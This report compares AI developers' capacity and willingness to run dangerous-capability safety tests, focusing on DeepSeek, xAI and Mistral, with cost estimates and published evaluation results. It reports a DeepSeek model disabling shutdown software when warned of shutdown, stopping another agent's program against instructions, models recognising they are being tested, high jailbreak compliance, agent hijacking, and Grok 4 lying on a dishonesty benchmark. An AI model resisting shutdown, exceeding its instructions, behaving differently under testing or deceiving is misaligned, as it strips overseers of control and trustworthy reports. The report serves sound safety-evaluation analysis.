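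Chinese companies may have a reason for secrecy that American ones lack. Chang and Hsiao report that Sarah Sun, head of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. A Chinese company that calls its own model risky, she said, may struggle to win over regulators and investors. If she is right, DeepSeek could be able and willing to test its models and still have good reason not to publish the results.

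The argument is plausible and fits the report of an unpublished evaluation well, but Chinese institutions do discuss these risks openly. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory named two DeepSeek models in a 2025 study that warned of AI systems copying themselves to other machines without human oversight. In the same year, China's internet regulator updated its governance framework to warn that AI might escape human control. Still, a regulator can describe a danger in general more easily than a company can say that its own product poses it.

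DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy also shows that a Chinese company can name these risks in public. The policy covers cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Actualno links it to a sharp change in Chinese attitudes over the previous year, so official caution may be a better explanation for DeepSeek's silence in 2025 than for any silence now.

Under the policy's central rule, DeepSeek may stop releasing the weights of a model at or above the frontier in one of these areas unless its analysis shows a margin of safety. The company only has to document that margin internally, so it could follow the policy strictly without publishing any results. How often the rule applies also depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the level of the best model in the world, a developer that trails by eight months would seldom have to apply the rule.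 Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes anything within a year of the best, the rule would cover most of DeepSeek's main releases.

### What the American government found

Outside tests can show what a model does even when its developer publishes nothing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the American and British testing bodies did not appear to be set up to run such tests in June 2025. Some of the most detailed results on DeepSeek therefore come from the US government, which has a stake in how Chinese models are perceived.

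CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, it compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic gives these figures, among others:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
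|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests when testers used publicly available jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% |
| Tried to leak security codes when testers hijacked an AI agent | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Solved tasks in Cybench, a test of cyber skills | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Repeated misleading official Chinese narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than the American ones, but V3.1 was also much less able to carry out a cyberattack. The harm a model can do depends on both, so the 95–100% figure doesn't measure danger by itself. A model that complies with every request but can do little may be less dangerous than a capable one that refuses nine times in ten. The figure becomes more worrying as the capability gap closes.

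The comparison is not quite even. TechRepublic says that CAISI ran the models from their weights and not through the companies' online services, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI presumably accessed those two through their developers, who may have added filters that a downloaded DeepSeek model lacks. However, gpt-oss has open weights, and if the 5–12% range includes it, as TechRepublic's wording suggests, then developers can train an open-weight model to resist these particular jailbreaks much better.

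There are also political reasons for caution about CAISI's results, since an evaluator with a stake in the outcome can choose which tests to run and which figures to emphasise. CAISI tested the models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the numbers wrong, and Cisco, a private company, had already found that a DeepSeek model blocked none of the harmful prompts in its test.

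The jailbreak result helps test the capacity explanation because the prompts were public, and DeepSeek could have tried them on its own models without biologists, hazardous material or unusual amounts of computing power. If the company had not noticed the problem, it was probably not looking. Fixing the problem is harder because engineers have to make the model refuse dangerous requests that can be disguised in many ways, without also refusing harmless ones. That takes skill and repeated testing. A lack of expertise could therefore explain why the weakness remained, but it would not explain a failure to notice it very well.

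The weakness also lasted through several versions. R1 (January 2025), R1-0528 (May) and V3.1 (August) all fall within the 95–100% range. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, likewise found that a publicly known weakness in one model persisted in the next. A developer with a working process for fixing flaws would collect such findings, assign someone to fix them and check the next version before release. Persistent flaws suggest that the developer lacks this process or puts launches ahead of it.

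CAISI's second evaluation of DeepSeek, from spring 2026, covered V4 Pro. Its main findings, a lag of about eight months and weaker scores on private tests, concern the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. They matter for safety mostly because a model's abilities affect how dangerous its release could be.

CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. The model's lag was thus about four months in cyber skills, compared with roughly six months overall. Z.ai would have needed its own cyber evaluation to know this before it published the weights.

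### What Fangcun AI found

In October 2026, Fangcun AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun describes itself as an independent safety organisation, and its core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls the report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. The report is a helpful check on CAISI because Fangcun has no obvious reason to make Chinese AI look bad.

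Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. They tested whether it would go beyond the user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. In one set of tests, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, and it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of them. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. During a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

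The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. This is some evidence that DeepSeek can improve its models' behaviour, but it does not show whether the company tried to, since better general instruction-following might have produced part of the gain. The drop from 39% to 2% also suggests that one clear instruction solves much of the shutdown problem, at least in a test, though users will not always think to give it.

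Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface between 4 and 25 October and received no funding, free computing or private access from the company. The new version came out on 17 October, so Fangcun had at most about nine days to test it. Fangcun compared it only with earlier versions, so the results don't show whether an American model would have done better than 39%.

Fangcun acknowledged that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use, so a good result may be too optimistic. Other Chinese models have the same tendency. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for awareness of being tested.

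Fangcun ran 34 evaluations within three weeks with only public access, which suggests that such tests need few resources. DeepSeek has at least as much access to its own model and far more computing power, so it almost certainly has enough of both to run similar tests. It could still lack people who know how to design them, though Fangcun's existence shows that such people work in Beijing. This reasoning does not extend to biological tests, for which an outside group would face the same shortage of sensitive material.

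### Working back from results to causes

When a developer publishes nothing, an outsider learns very little about whether it lacks the capacity or has chosen not to publish, because silence is likely in both cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. She expects a developer to publish nothing 95% of the time if it lacks the capacity and 90% of the time if it is unwilling. Seeing that a developer has published nothing should raise her probability that it lacks the capacity only from 50% to 51%.

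She would learn more from a badly designed test. Suppose that 20% of developers without the capacity would publish a poor biological test, but only 5% of unwilling ones would. If she then sees such a test, the probability that the developer lacks the capacity rises to 80%. The 5% figure is a guess, and an unwilling developer might publish an easy test on purpose to look responsible. Even so, a flawed report is better evidence of inability than no report. Developers have published so few results that outsiders seldom get the chance to judge how competent they are.

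Weak safeguards are also ambiguous evidence of a lack of capacity. DeepSeek's vulnerability to public jailbreaks took few resources to find and persisted through several versions, which suggests that a lack of capacity was not the only cause. A firmer conclusion would require knowing whether DeepSeek had assigned anyone to the problem and what else those people had to do before the next launch.

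## The people, money and computing power that evaluation needs

Outsiders do not know how many people DeepSeek assigns to safety testing. DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the company survey for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But paper credits, job advertisements and funding reports give a fair idea of what DeepSeek could afford. A minimal testing programme would cost it roughly $6m a year, on assumptions explained below, and it raised about $7bn in June 2026. It would probably have more difficulty finding people with the right experience than paying them.

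### What the tests involve

Cyber tests mostly run as software, so engineers can automate much of the work. According to Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 35 hacking challenges and 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated computer networks, with 16 attempts at each. Building those networks and keeping them cut off from the real internet takes security engineers, ideally ones who have found vulnerabilities themselves. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and Anthropic reports that the newest models have mastered nearly all the traditional hacking challenges. A follower can keep using tests that are too easy for the leaders' models, but only while its own models remain weaker.

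Biological tests depend much more on experts. Nine biologists and two chemists tried to get Opus 4.7's help with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 people with doctorates on one set of laboratory questions and with 12 on another. On the second set, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so a model that scored 40% would have beaten most of the specialists, but a developer without the comparison might take that score for a fail. The test material also needs protection, and Meta ran its sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated group of computers.

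Tests for loss of control check whether a model deceives its users, evades oversight or behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. They mainly require researchers who can design realistic scenarios and read long records of a model's reasoning. Meta commissioned Apollo Research to do some of this work. Fangcun's 34 evaluations suggest that a small team can do a useful part of such testing without special facilities.

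In all these areas, a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, whose weights it published, and trained the model on biological and cyber tasks to estimate what a determined misuser could get it to do. Any developer that releases open weights has good reason to do the same, and a company that trains strong models already employs people who know how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thorough elicitation and set times for testing among the things that developers' policies share.

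A rough minimum for one major release might look like this. The staff numbers and times are estimates, because developers rarely publish theirs.

| Risk | People | Knowledge that is hard to replace | Facilities and computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Four engineers | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Isolated networks; thousands of attempts by the model | Three weeks |
| Biological and chemical | Two staff scientists and about ten outside experts | Virology, laboratory practice, chemistry | Isolated computers and restricted questions; little computing | Four to six weeks |
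| Loss of control | Three researchers | Designing scenarios and interpreting a model's reasoning | Software sandboxes; hundreds or thousands of attempts | Three weeks |

Different people can work on the three areas at the same time. Two of the companies that responded to the Future of Life Institute said they had, at least once, given an outside tester more than two weeks of continuous access before a release. A schedule of three to six weeks is therefore not excessive, though it is long enough to delay a launch.

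### A biology trial that few companies could run alone

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to test them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave some participants access to language models and the others only the internet, then set them tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference, about four people against five, was not significant.

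So few successes also limit what the trial can rule out. Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without a model and that a model raises this to 12%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at a 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. Even a study with 153 participants, which is large for this kind of work, can miss an effect that most people would consider serious.

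A trial like this needs a laboratory, supervisors, ethical approval and months of people's time. At a guess of $10,000 to $20,000 per participant, a trial with 153 participants would cost between $1.5m and $3.1m. Even Google DeepMind, which has far more money than any of the newer developers, relied on early results from an outside organisation, Panoplia Laboratories, for its laboratory evidence on Gemini.

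Repeating a trial for every model makes little sense. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, developers had released stronger models than the ones the participants had used. A follower has a small advantage here, because it can learn from a trial of a leader's model from last year if its own new model is about as capable in biology and it has tested both well enough to know that. A follower's failure to run its own trial is therefore weak evidence that it is unwilling to evaluate its models, though skipping a much cheaper written test is harder to excuse.

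### Who works on safety

DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees in 2025, according to outside estimates cited in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*, compared with 2,000 for ByteDance's Doubao, 3,000 for Anthropic and more than 5,000 for OpenAI. 龙's *DeepSeek大扩招！* gives outside estimates of 300 to 500 by September 2026. A team of 12 testers would have been more than 6% of DeepSeek's workforce in 2025, but only 2% to 4% in September 2026. A staff shortage is therefore a better explanation for missing tests in 2025 than in late 2026.

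The most detailed data on who these people are cover an earlier period. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of 211 of the 223 contributors to five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025. For the V3 model, DeepSeek credited 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, with no category for safety. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek lacked safety staff, since someone who tests for dangerous capabilities could easily be listed under research and engineering.

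The median DeepSeek researcher had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median contributor to the system card for OpenAI's o1 had more citations (338) but a slightly lower h-index (6). Citations do not measure safety expertise, but these figures suggest that DeepSeek had people who could learn to run an evaluation.

Zegart and Johnston's data on DeepSeek's contributors are much less informative about biology. The data come from a public catalogue of research papers, which links some of the contributors to Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Some of those entries may belong to other people with the same names, so they don't establish that DeepSeek employs biologists.

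In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, and it opened 33 positions. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek展開大規模招聘，擬將所有部門人手擴充至少一倍* (2026) lists seven categories, none of them for safety: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations, product, data strategy, deep-learning research and support functions. A virologist could have applied for the one position open to exceptional people from any field, but DeepSeek was not specifically looking for one.

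In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more jobs, all for engineers to work on servers or the computing platform for AI agents. 聯合新聞網's *Agent基建新戰場 DeepSeek招150人加碼工程化* notes that none were research positions. The advertisements show that DeepSeek could plan a very large expansion of staff when it considered the work important. They do not prove that it has no testers, because it may recruit safety staff privately or move existing employees.

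Some of what DeepSeek was building would also help with safety tests. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek再度大规模招人*, reports that the company's computing platform hosts thousands of sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run software without affecting other systems. Cyber evaluations need such environments. The leader of the team that was hiring also named evaluation tasks among the rapidly growing workloads. Most of these tasks probably measure how well the models write code or use tools, but a company that runs them at scale already has much of the routine for testing a model before release.

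DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 creates a clearer need for testers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek must test for all four of the policy's risk areas in every model it plans to release with open weights, without the filters that protect its online service. A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in one of those areas. *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

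This committee decides whether to release models, which is a separate task from testing them. Its members may have other full-time jobs, and none of those listed is a biologist, although the committee can invite outside experts. It cannot tell whether a model matches the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks unless somebody has measured both, so DeepSeek needs at least basic testing capacity to follow its own policy.

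Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a more specific answer, saying that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and filters. It also said that it had tested the same version of its flagship model that it released, and described an emergency plan with a round-the-clock duty roster. These answers are unverified but, if accurate, show that Z.ai has some safety capacity. Z.ai published no details of biological or cyber evaluations for GLM-5, so it is unclear whether anyone at the center works on them.

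TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that sources, generates, cleans and checks data for ByteDance's models. The article says the unit grew out of a data team and is led by Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Good data can make a model safer, but none of the work described involves testing for dangerous capabilities, so the word "safety" in the department's name may be misleading.

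The Future of Life Institute identifies a safety layer in Alibaba's Qwen team and another in its security team, but doesn't give the size of either. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although xAI had published biology and chemistry results for Grok 4.1. Those results are weak evidence of wider capacity, because a company can run public question sets without a dedicated team. Mistral's safety staffing is unknown. The institute's survey did not cover Moonshot AI, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that the company had restricted offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. To check that such limits work, Moonshot AI needs someone who can test a model's cyber abilities.

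### What a benchmark run costs

The price customers pay for a model gives a rough upper estimate of what it costs the developer to test it. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) lists prices of $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The cost of a test depends mostly on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

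Simple tests cost very little. Vals AI paid $0.02 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, so the whole set cost about $10. Its broader index, which includes much longer tasks, cost $2.50 per test. At that price, running Anthropic's 1,507 tasks on software flaws once would cost about $3,800, and running them five times would cost about $19,000.

Long attacks on simulated networks cost more. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens of input and two million tokens of output, the input costs $132 and the output about $8, or about $140 in total. The input is so large because the model repeatedly rereads its earlier work. At that price, OpenAI's design of 15 networks with 16 attempts each would cost about $34,000. The real cost could be lower, since providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed.

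Hiring 11 specialists for five days at $1,500 a day each would cost $82,500, more than the $53,000 for the two sets of cyber tests together. Trying to attack real software can also be more expensive. Epoch AI gives a figure of roughly $1,000 per working Firefox attack. At that rate, a hundred attacks would cost about $100,000, which is still much less than a laboratory trial with 153 people.

### Whether a shortage of chips explains missing tests

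American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites several industry contacts at an AI conference in Shanghai who blamed these controls for poor safety work. They argued that a laboratory with little computing power has less left for testing and is more likely to cut corners.

The shortage is real, and the same contacts described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones. But companies that want the controls lifted have an interest in making this argument, and Graylin and colleagues report that removal from American restriction lists was the request they heard most often. They also judge that the laboratories now manage the scarcity and that it is no longer a crisis. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) notes reports that large Chinese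 technology companies were buying controlled Nvidia B300 chips directly.

The token prices make it possible to check the size of the problem. Suppose that one release requires the following tests:

- five runs of the short cyber tasks, at $19,000
- the network attacks, at $34,000
- 34 loss-of-control scenarios with 100 attempts at each, at $8,500
- extra training to remove refusals and bring out dangerous skills, at an assumed $100,000.

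The total is about $160,000 per release. Doubling it to allow for failed and repeated runs gives $320,000, or $1.3m for four releases a year. According to unconfirmed reports that 刘 cites, DeepSeek's annual recurring revenue has reached $500m. If most of that comes from selling use of its models, the tests would use about 0.25% of the computing it sells. Even if all the tests for one release ran within three weeks, they would use only about 1% of the computing it sells in that time.

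The tests would not take long to run either. Vals AI measured an average of 58 minutes per task. At that speed, running 1,507 tasks five times each, with 500 running at once, would take about 15 hours.

Scarce chips may still limit other safety work. Monitoring every conversation takes more computing as the number of users grows, unlike testing a model before release. If monitoring used another 5% of the computing that DeepSeek sells, it would cost about $25m a year at customer prices. Repeating dangerous-capability tests throughout training also takes more computing than running them once at the end, and adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineers' time that could go to building tests. Chip shortages could therefore explain weak monitoring or a general lack of engineers' time, but they are a poor explanation for a missing set of cyber results.

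Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority of their own. This may matter more, because if managers fund only the tests that officials require, extra chips will probably go to training models and serving customers.

### What a minimal programme would cost

The following budget is for a Chinese developer with four major releases a year. It covers cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control tests but no laboratory trial. The team has 12 members: the nine staff in the earlier table, two engineers who maintain the testing software, and a leader who plans the work and writes up the results.

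Pay is the largest item in the budget. DeepSeek advertises up to 90,000 yuan a month for deep-learning engineers and pays 14 monthly salaries a year, according to 聯合新聞網. At seven yuan to the dollar, the top salary is $180,000 a year. The budget uses this figure because experienced testers are scarce.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people at $180,000, plus 50% for benefits and overheads | $3.2m |
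| Outside experts | 11 specialists for five days per release at $1,500 a day, plus $40,000 for a yearly comparison with human experts | $0.4m |
| Outside testing companies | Two contracts of $250,000 | $0.5m |
| Computing | $320,000 per release | $1.3m |
| Isolated computers and secure storage | A yearly allowance | $0.3m |
| Total | | $5.7m |

Several of these figures are guesses, and the total could reasonably be half or twice as much. A team of 24 would add $3.2m, while doubling the computing power would add only $1.3m. A yearly laboratory trial would bring the total to between $7m and $9m. The budget leaves out safeguards, monitoring and the cost of delaying a launch, and that delay was by far the largest item in the earlier illustrative example.

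A year of testing at $5.7m would cost nearly as much as the roughly $6m DeepSeek reported for training V3, but DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars, and testing would cost only about 1% of that.

Pay is a more useful comparison. The advertised range for DeepSeek's full-stack engineers has a midpoint of 55,000 yuan a month, or $110,000 a year. At that rate, the 150 engineers DeepSeek wanted to hire in September would cost $16.5m a year before overheads, about three times the testing budget. If DeepSeek has 400 employees and pays them the same on average, its payroll is about $44m a year, and the testing programme would equal 13% of that. The expense would be noticeable but would not threaten the company.

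DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.1bn) in June 2026. The company may have been more careful with money before then, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was rich enough to put in 20 billion yuan of the total himself, according to 聯合新聞網's *下一代AI人才需求是什麼？*. He also kept full voting control, according to ETO. The testing budget was therefore largely his decision, both before and after the new investors arrived.

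For other developers, the same programme would take up a larger share of revenue or cost more. It would equal about 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. xAI would have to pay American salaries, which Qian puts at roughly eight times the Chinese level for AI researchers. If the same ratio applied to safety testers, xAI's staff would cost about $26m and the whole programme about $28m. Safety testers may earn less than the most sought-after researchers, which would make these estimates too high.

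### What takes longer to acquire

Computing time is the quickest to get, and a developer that already sells access to its models only has to reserve some for itself. Expert advice takes a few weeks to arrange. Developers can also hire outside evaluators. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that, besides Apollo Research, it used Irregular for cyber tests and SecureBio, among others, for biological work. Chinese companies may find it harder to hire Western evaluators, because either side could object to sharing an unreleased model.

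China has possible partners for evaluation. Graylin and colleagues consider the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. It trains large models, so its staff know how training choices affect test results. But training models also makes it a competitor, so DeepSeek might hesitate to show it a model before launch.

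Hiring takes longer, but China already has researchers with relevant experience. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and identified 11 research groups behind a substantial portion of them. DeepSeek could have recruited from those groups more than two years ago. Its own engineers also have some relevant experience. Concordia AI has described how they limit reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

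Someone who has written a good safety paper may still need months of practice to run a reliable evaluation, and longer to judge a borderline result on a biological one. Managers also have to trust that person's judgment enough to delay a launch. Organizations that hold hazardous test questions will want to know a developer before they share anything.

A well-funded developer could probably build useful cyber and loss-of-control tests within three to six months of deciding to do so, and credible biological tests in a year or more. By that estimate, DeepSeek, which raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, could have the cyber and loss-of-control tests by the end of 2026 and the biological tests in mid-2027 or later. If a major DeepSeek release in spring 2027 lacks a cyber evaluation, a shortage of money, chips or time to hire will be a weak excuse. A missing biological evaluation would be easier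 to excuse until later that year.

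## Comparing developers by age, size and wealth

If developers skip safety work mainly for lack of means, then older, larger and richer developers should do more of it. The youngest companies do tend to publish the least about safety, but among the rest, older companies don't consistently publish more. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has a much better record than Alibaba, founded in 1999. xAI had billions of dollars when it launched Grok 4 without a safety report.

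### Ten developers compared

The table lists the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, in order of score. It also includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. A panel of seven experts scored the companies on the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the scores do not reflect DeepSeek's December policy. Comparable headcounts do not exist for most of these developers, so the table gives whatever best indicates their scale.

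| Developer | Founded | Staff or money | First safety framework | Dangerous-capability results for the graded flagship | Outside testers before its release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 3,000 staff (2025) | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Over 5,000 staff (2025) | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Part of Alphabet | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
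| Meta | 2004 | Large listed company | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | $105m revenue (2025) | None by June 2026 | One cyber score, no risk assessment | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Large listed company | None by June 2026 | None published | None known | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | $6bn raised in December 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Yes, but narrow | None named | 0.65 |
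| DeepSeek | 2023 | 300–500 staff; $7.1bn raised in June 2026 | December 2026 | None published | None known | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | €1.7bn raised in September 2025 | None by June 2026 | None published | None known | 0.33 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | State-backed | July 2025 | Published tests of many developers' models | Worked with Concordia AI | Not graded |

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, as the capacity explanation predicts. Across all nine graded companies, the rank correlation between age and score is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that every older company scored higher than every younger one. With so few companies, chance could easily produce such a correlation. The positive correlation also depends entirely on those three companies, since among the other six it is about −0.66, meaning that younger companies tended to score higher.

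A company's age is a poor guide to its people's experience. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI with years of relevant experience. Alibaba, by contrast, was selling goods and Meta was running social networks long before either trained language models.

Anthropic and xAI each completed a first safety framework in their third year, so xAI was not slow for its age. But xAI wrote its framework later, when it could read several published ones, while Anthropic had no model to copy in 2023.

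Country predicts the results in the table better than age does. All five American-owned companies published dangerous-capability results for their flagship models, and none of the other four published a comparable risk assessment. The effect of open weights is hard to separate from that of country, because the three graded flagships with open weights came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, none of which is American-owned. Nine companies are too few to show which of these differences matters. However, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a developer can release a model's weights and still test it for dangerous capabilities.

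The table also records what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it can't verify the companies' claims. Its overall score also covers matters such as whistleblowing and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba have higher overall scores than xAI, but for risk assessment alone the panel gave each of them an F and xAI a D−.

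### xAI had the money and documented late

The Seoul commitments gave xAI until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) has a file name dated 10 February, the first day of the summit, but it was unfinished. Its limit for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work, was "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI intended to choose its benchmarks and limits in a later version.

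xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes an hour-long demonstration in which Musk said the model was at PhD level in everything. On 17 July, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI had still not published a system card. It said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

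xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The final framework has the same date. The card reports these results, among others, from tests with the safeguards removed:

| Test | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 60–71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 44–47% | 38.4% |
| CyBench, 40 hacking challenges | 43% | No figure given |

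The card does not show whether xAI ran the virology test before or after launching Grok 4 in July. Either xAI knew at launch that the model scored about three times as high as the experts and kept the result to itself for six weeks, or it sold the model to the public without knowing. The card also does not show how safe Grok 4 was in July, because it describes the versions available in August, which had filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

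Lack of money does not explain the delay. The $28m a year estimated earlier for a testing programme at American salaries is less than 0.5% of the $6bn that xAI raised in December 2024. Lack of expertise is also a weak explanation, because the biology tests are existing question sets and xAI ran the hacking challenges with free software from the British AI Security Institute. A small team may still have been too busy to write up the results, but xAI could have hired more people or launched later.

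The card also reports that other organisations tested Grok 4's cyber skills and found it weaker than a human professional in complete attacks. The card doesn't name these organisations, so outsiders can't ask them about their tests. xAI could have named them without doing more testing, unless they had asked for anonymity.

The final framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), set numerical thresholds for deciding whether a model was safe enough, but they were not always demanding. For misalignment, the model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, which first gives the model a reason to lie, then separately asks what it believes, and counts the cases where the two answers conflict. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and therefore passed. xAI published the limit and the passing result on the same date, so outsiders have little reason to think the limit could have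 stopped the launch. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

xAI's documentation improved quickly after that. The Grok 4.1 card has the date of the model's release, 17 November 2025, so within three months the company could publish on time. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 31 December, xAI (2025) rewrote its policy, a day before California's law on frontier AI took effect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the framework that xAI (2026) updated on 30 June uses terms from the European Union's code of practice. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI. Its card for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, also lists tests of the model as an agent in biology, although SpaceXAI describes the card's primary purpose as showing where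 the model is most useful.

The company may have improved this quickly because it already had the means and gave the work a higher priority once it faced public criticism and legal duties. It may also simply have learned from experience, because a second model card is much easier to produce than a first.

xAI nevertheless fell from fourth place to seventh between the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and it stopped answering the company survey during that time. The drop is weak evidence that xAI's testing got worse, since the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use. The panel also marked xAI down heavily because users had generated sexual images of minors with Grok.

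xAI's reward scheme for people who report security flaws is more revealing. According to the institute, the scheme pays up to $20,000 for a critical flaw, and staff usually assess reports within about a day. But it explicitly excludes problems with the model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks. xAI already has the budget and the procedure for such reports, so the exclusion looks mostly like a choice, though judging a jailbreak takes different skills from judging a software flaw.

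### Mistral and smaller companies that wrote frameworks

The capacity explanation is more plausible for Mistral. It is young, much smaller than the American leaders and based in Europe, where fewer people have worked on dangerous-capability evaluations. It signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by June 2026. It released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 without dangerous-capability results.

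However, Mistral had just raised €1.7bn. The minimal testing programme described earlier would cost $5.7m a year at Chinese salaries, and even twice that would be less than 1% of the money raised. Mistral would still have needed time to find testers, especially in biology. But it could have published a basic cyber test, or a policy stating what it would test and when.

Mistral's safety gaps may also reflect its leaders' beliefs about risk, rather than limited capacity. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's leaders consistently play down the most extreme AI risks and sometimes dismiss them. A manager who thinks a danger is imaginary will not hire people to measure it. In Kagan and Scholz's terms, Mistral may be an objector, in which case free training would change little.

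Mistral Large 3 also did badly on AIR-Bench, an outside test of refusals with 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. It refused appropriately only 40% of the time, while the next-lowest scores, for models from Google and xAI, were 77%. It scored 91% on SimpleSafetyTests, another set of harmful requests, so Mistral can train a model to refuse, but its refusals are not nearly as broad or robust as those of its rivals. Mistral may consider a less restrictive model more useful to its customers.

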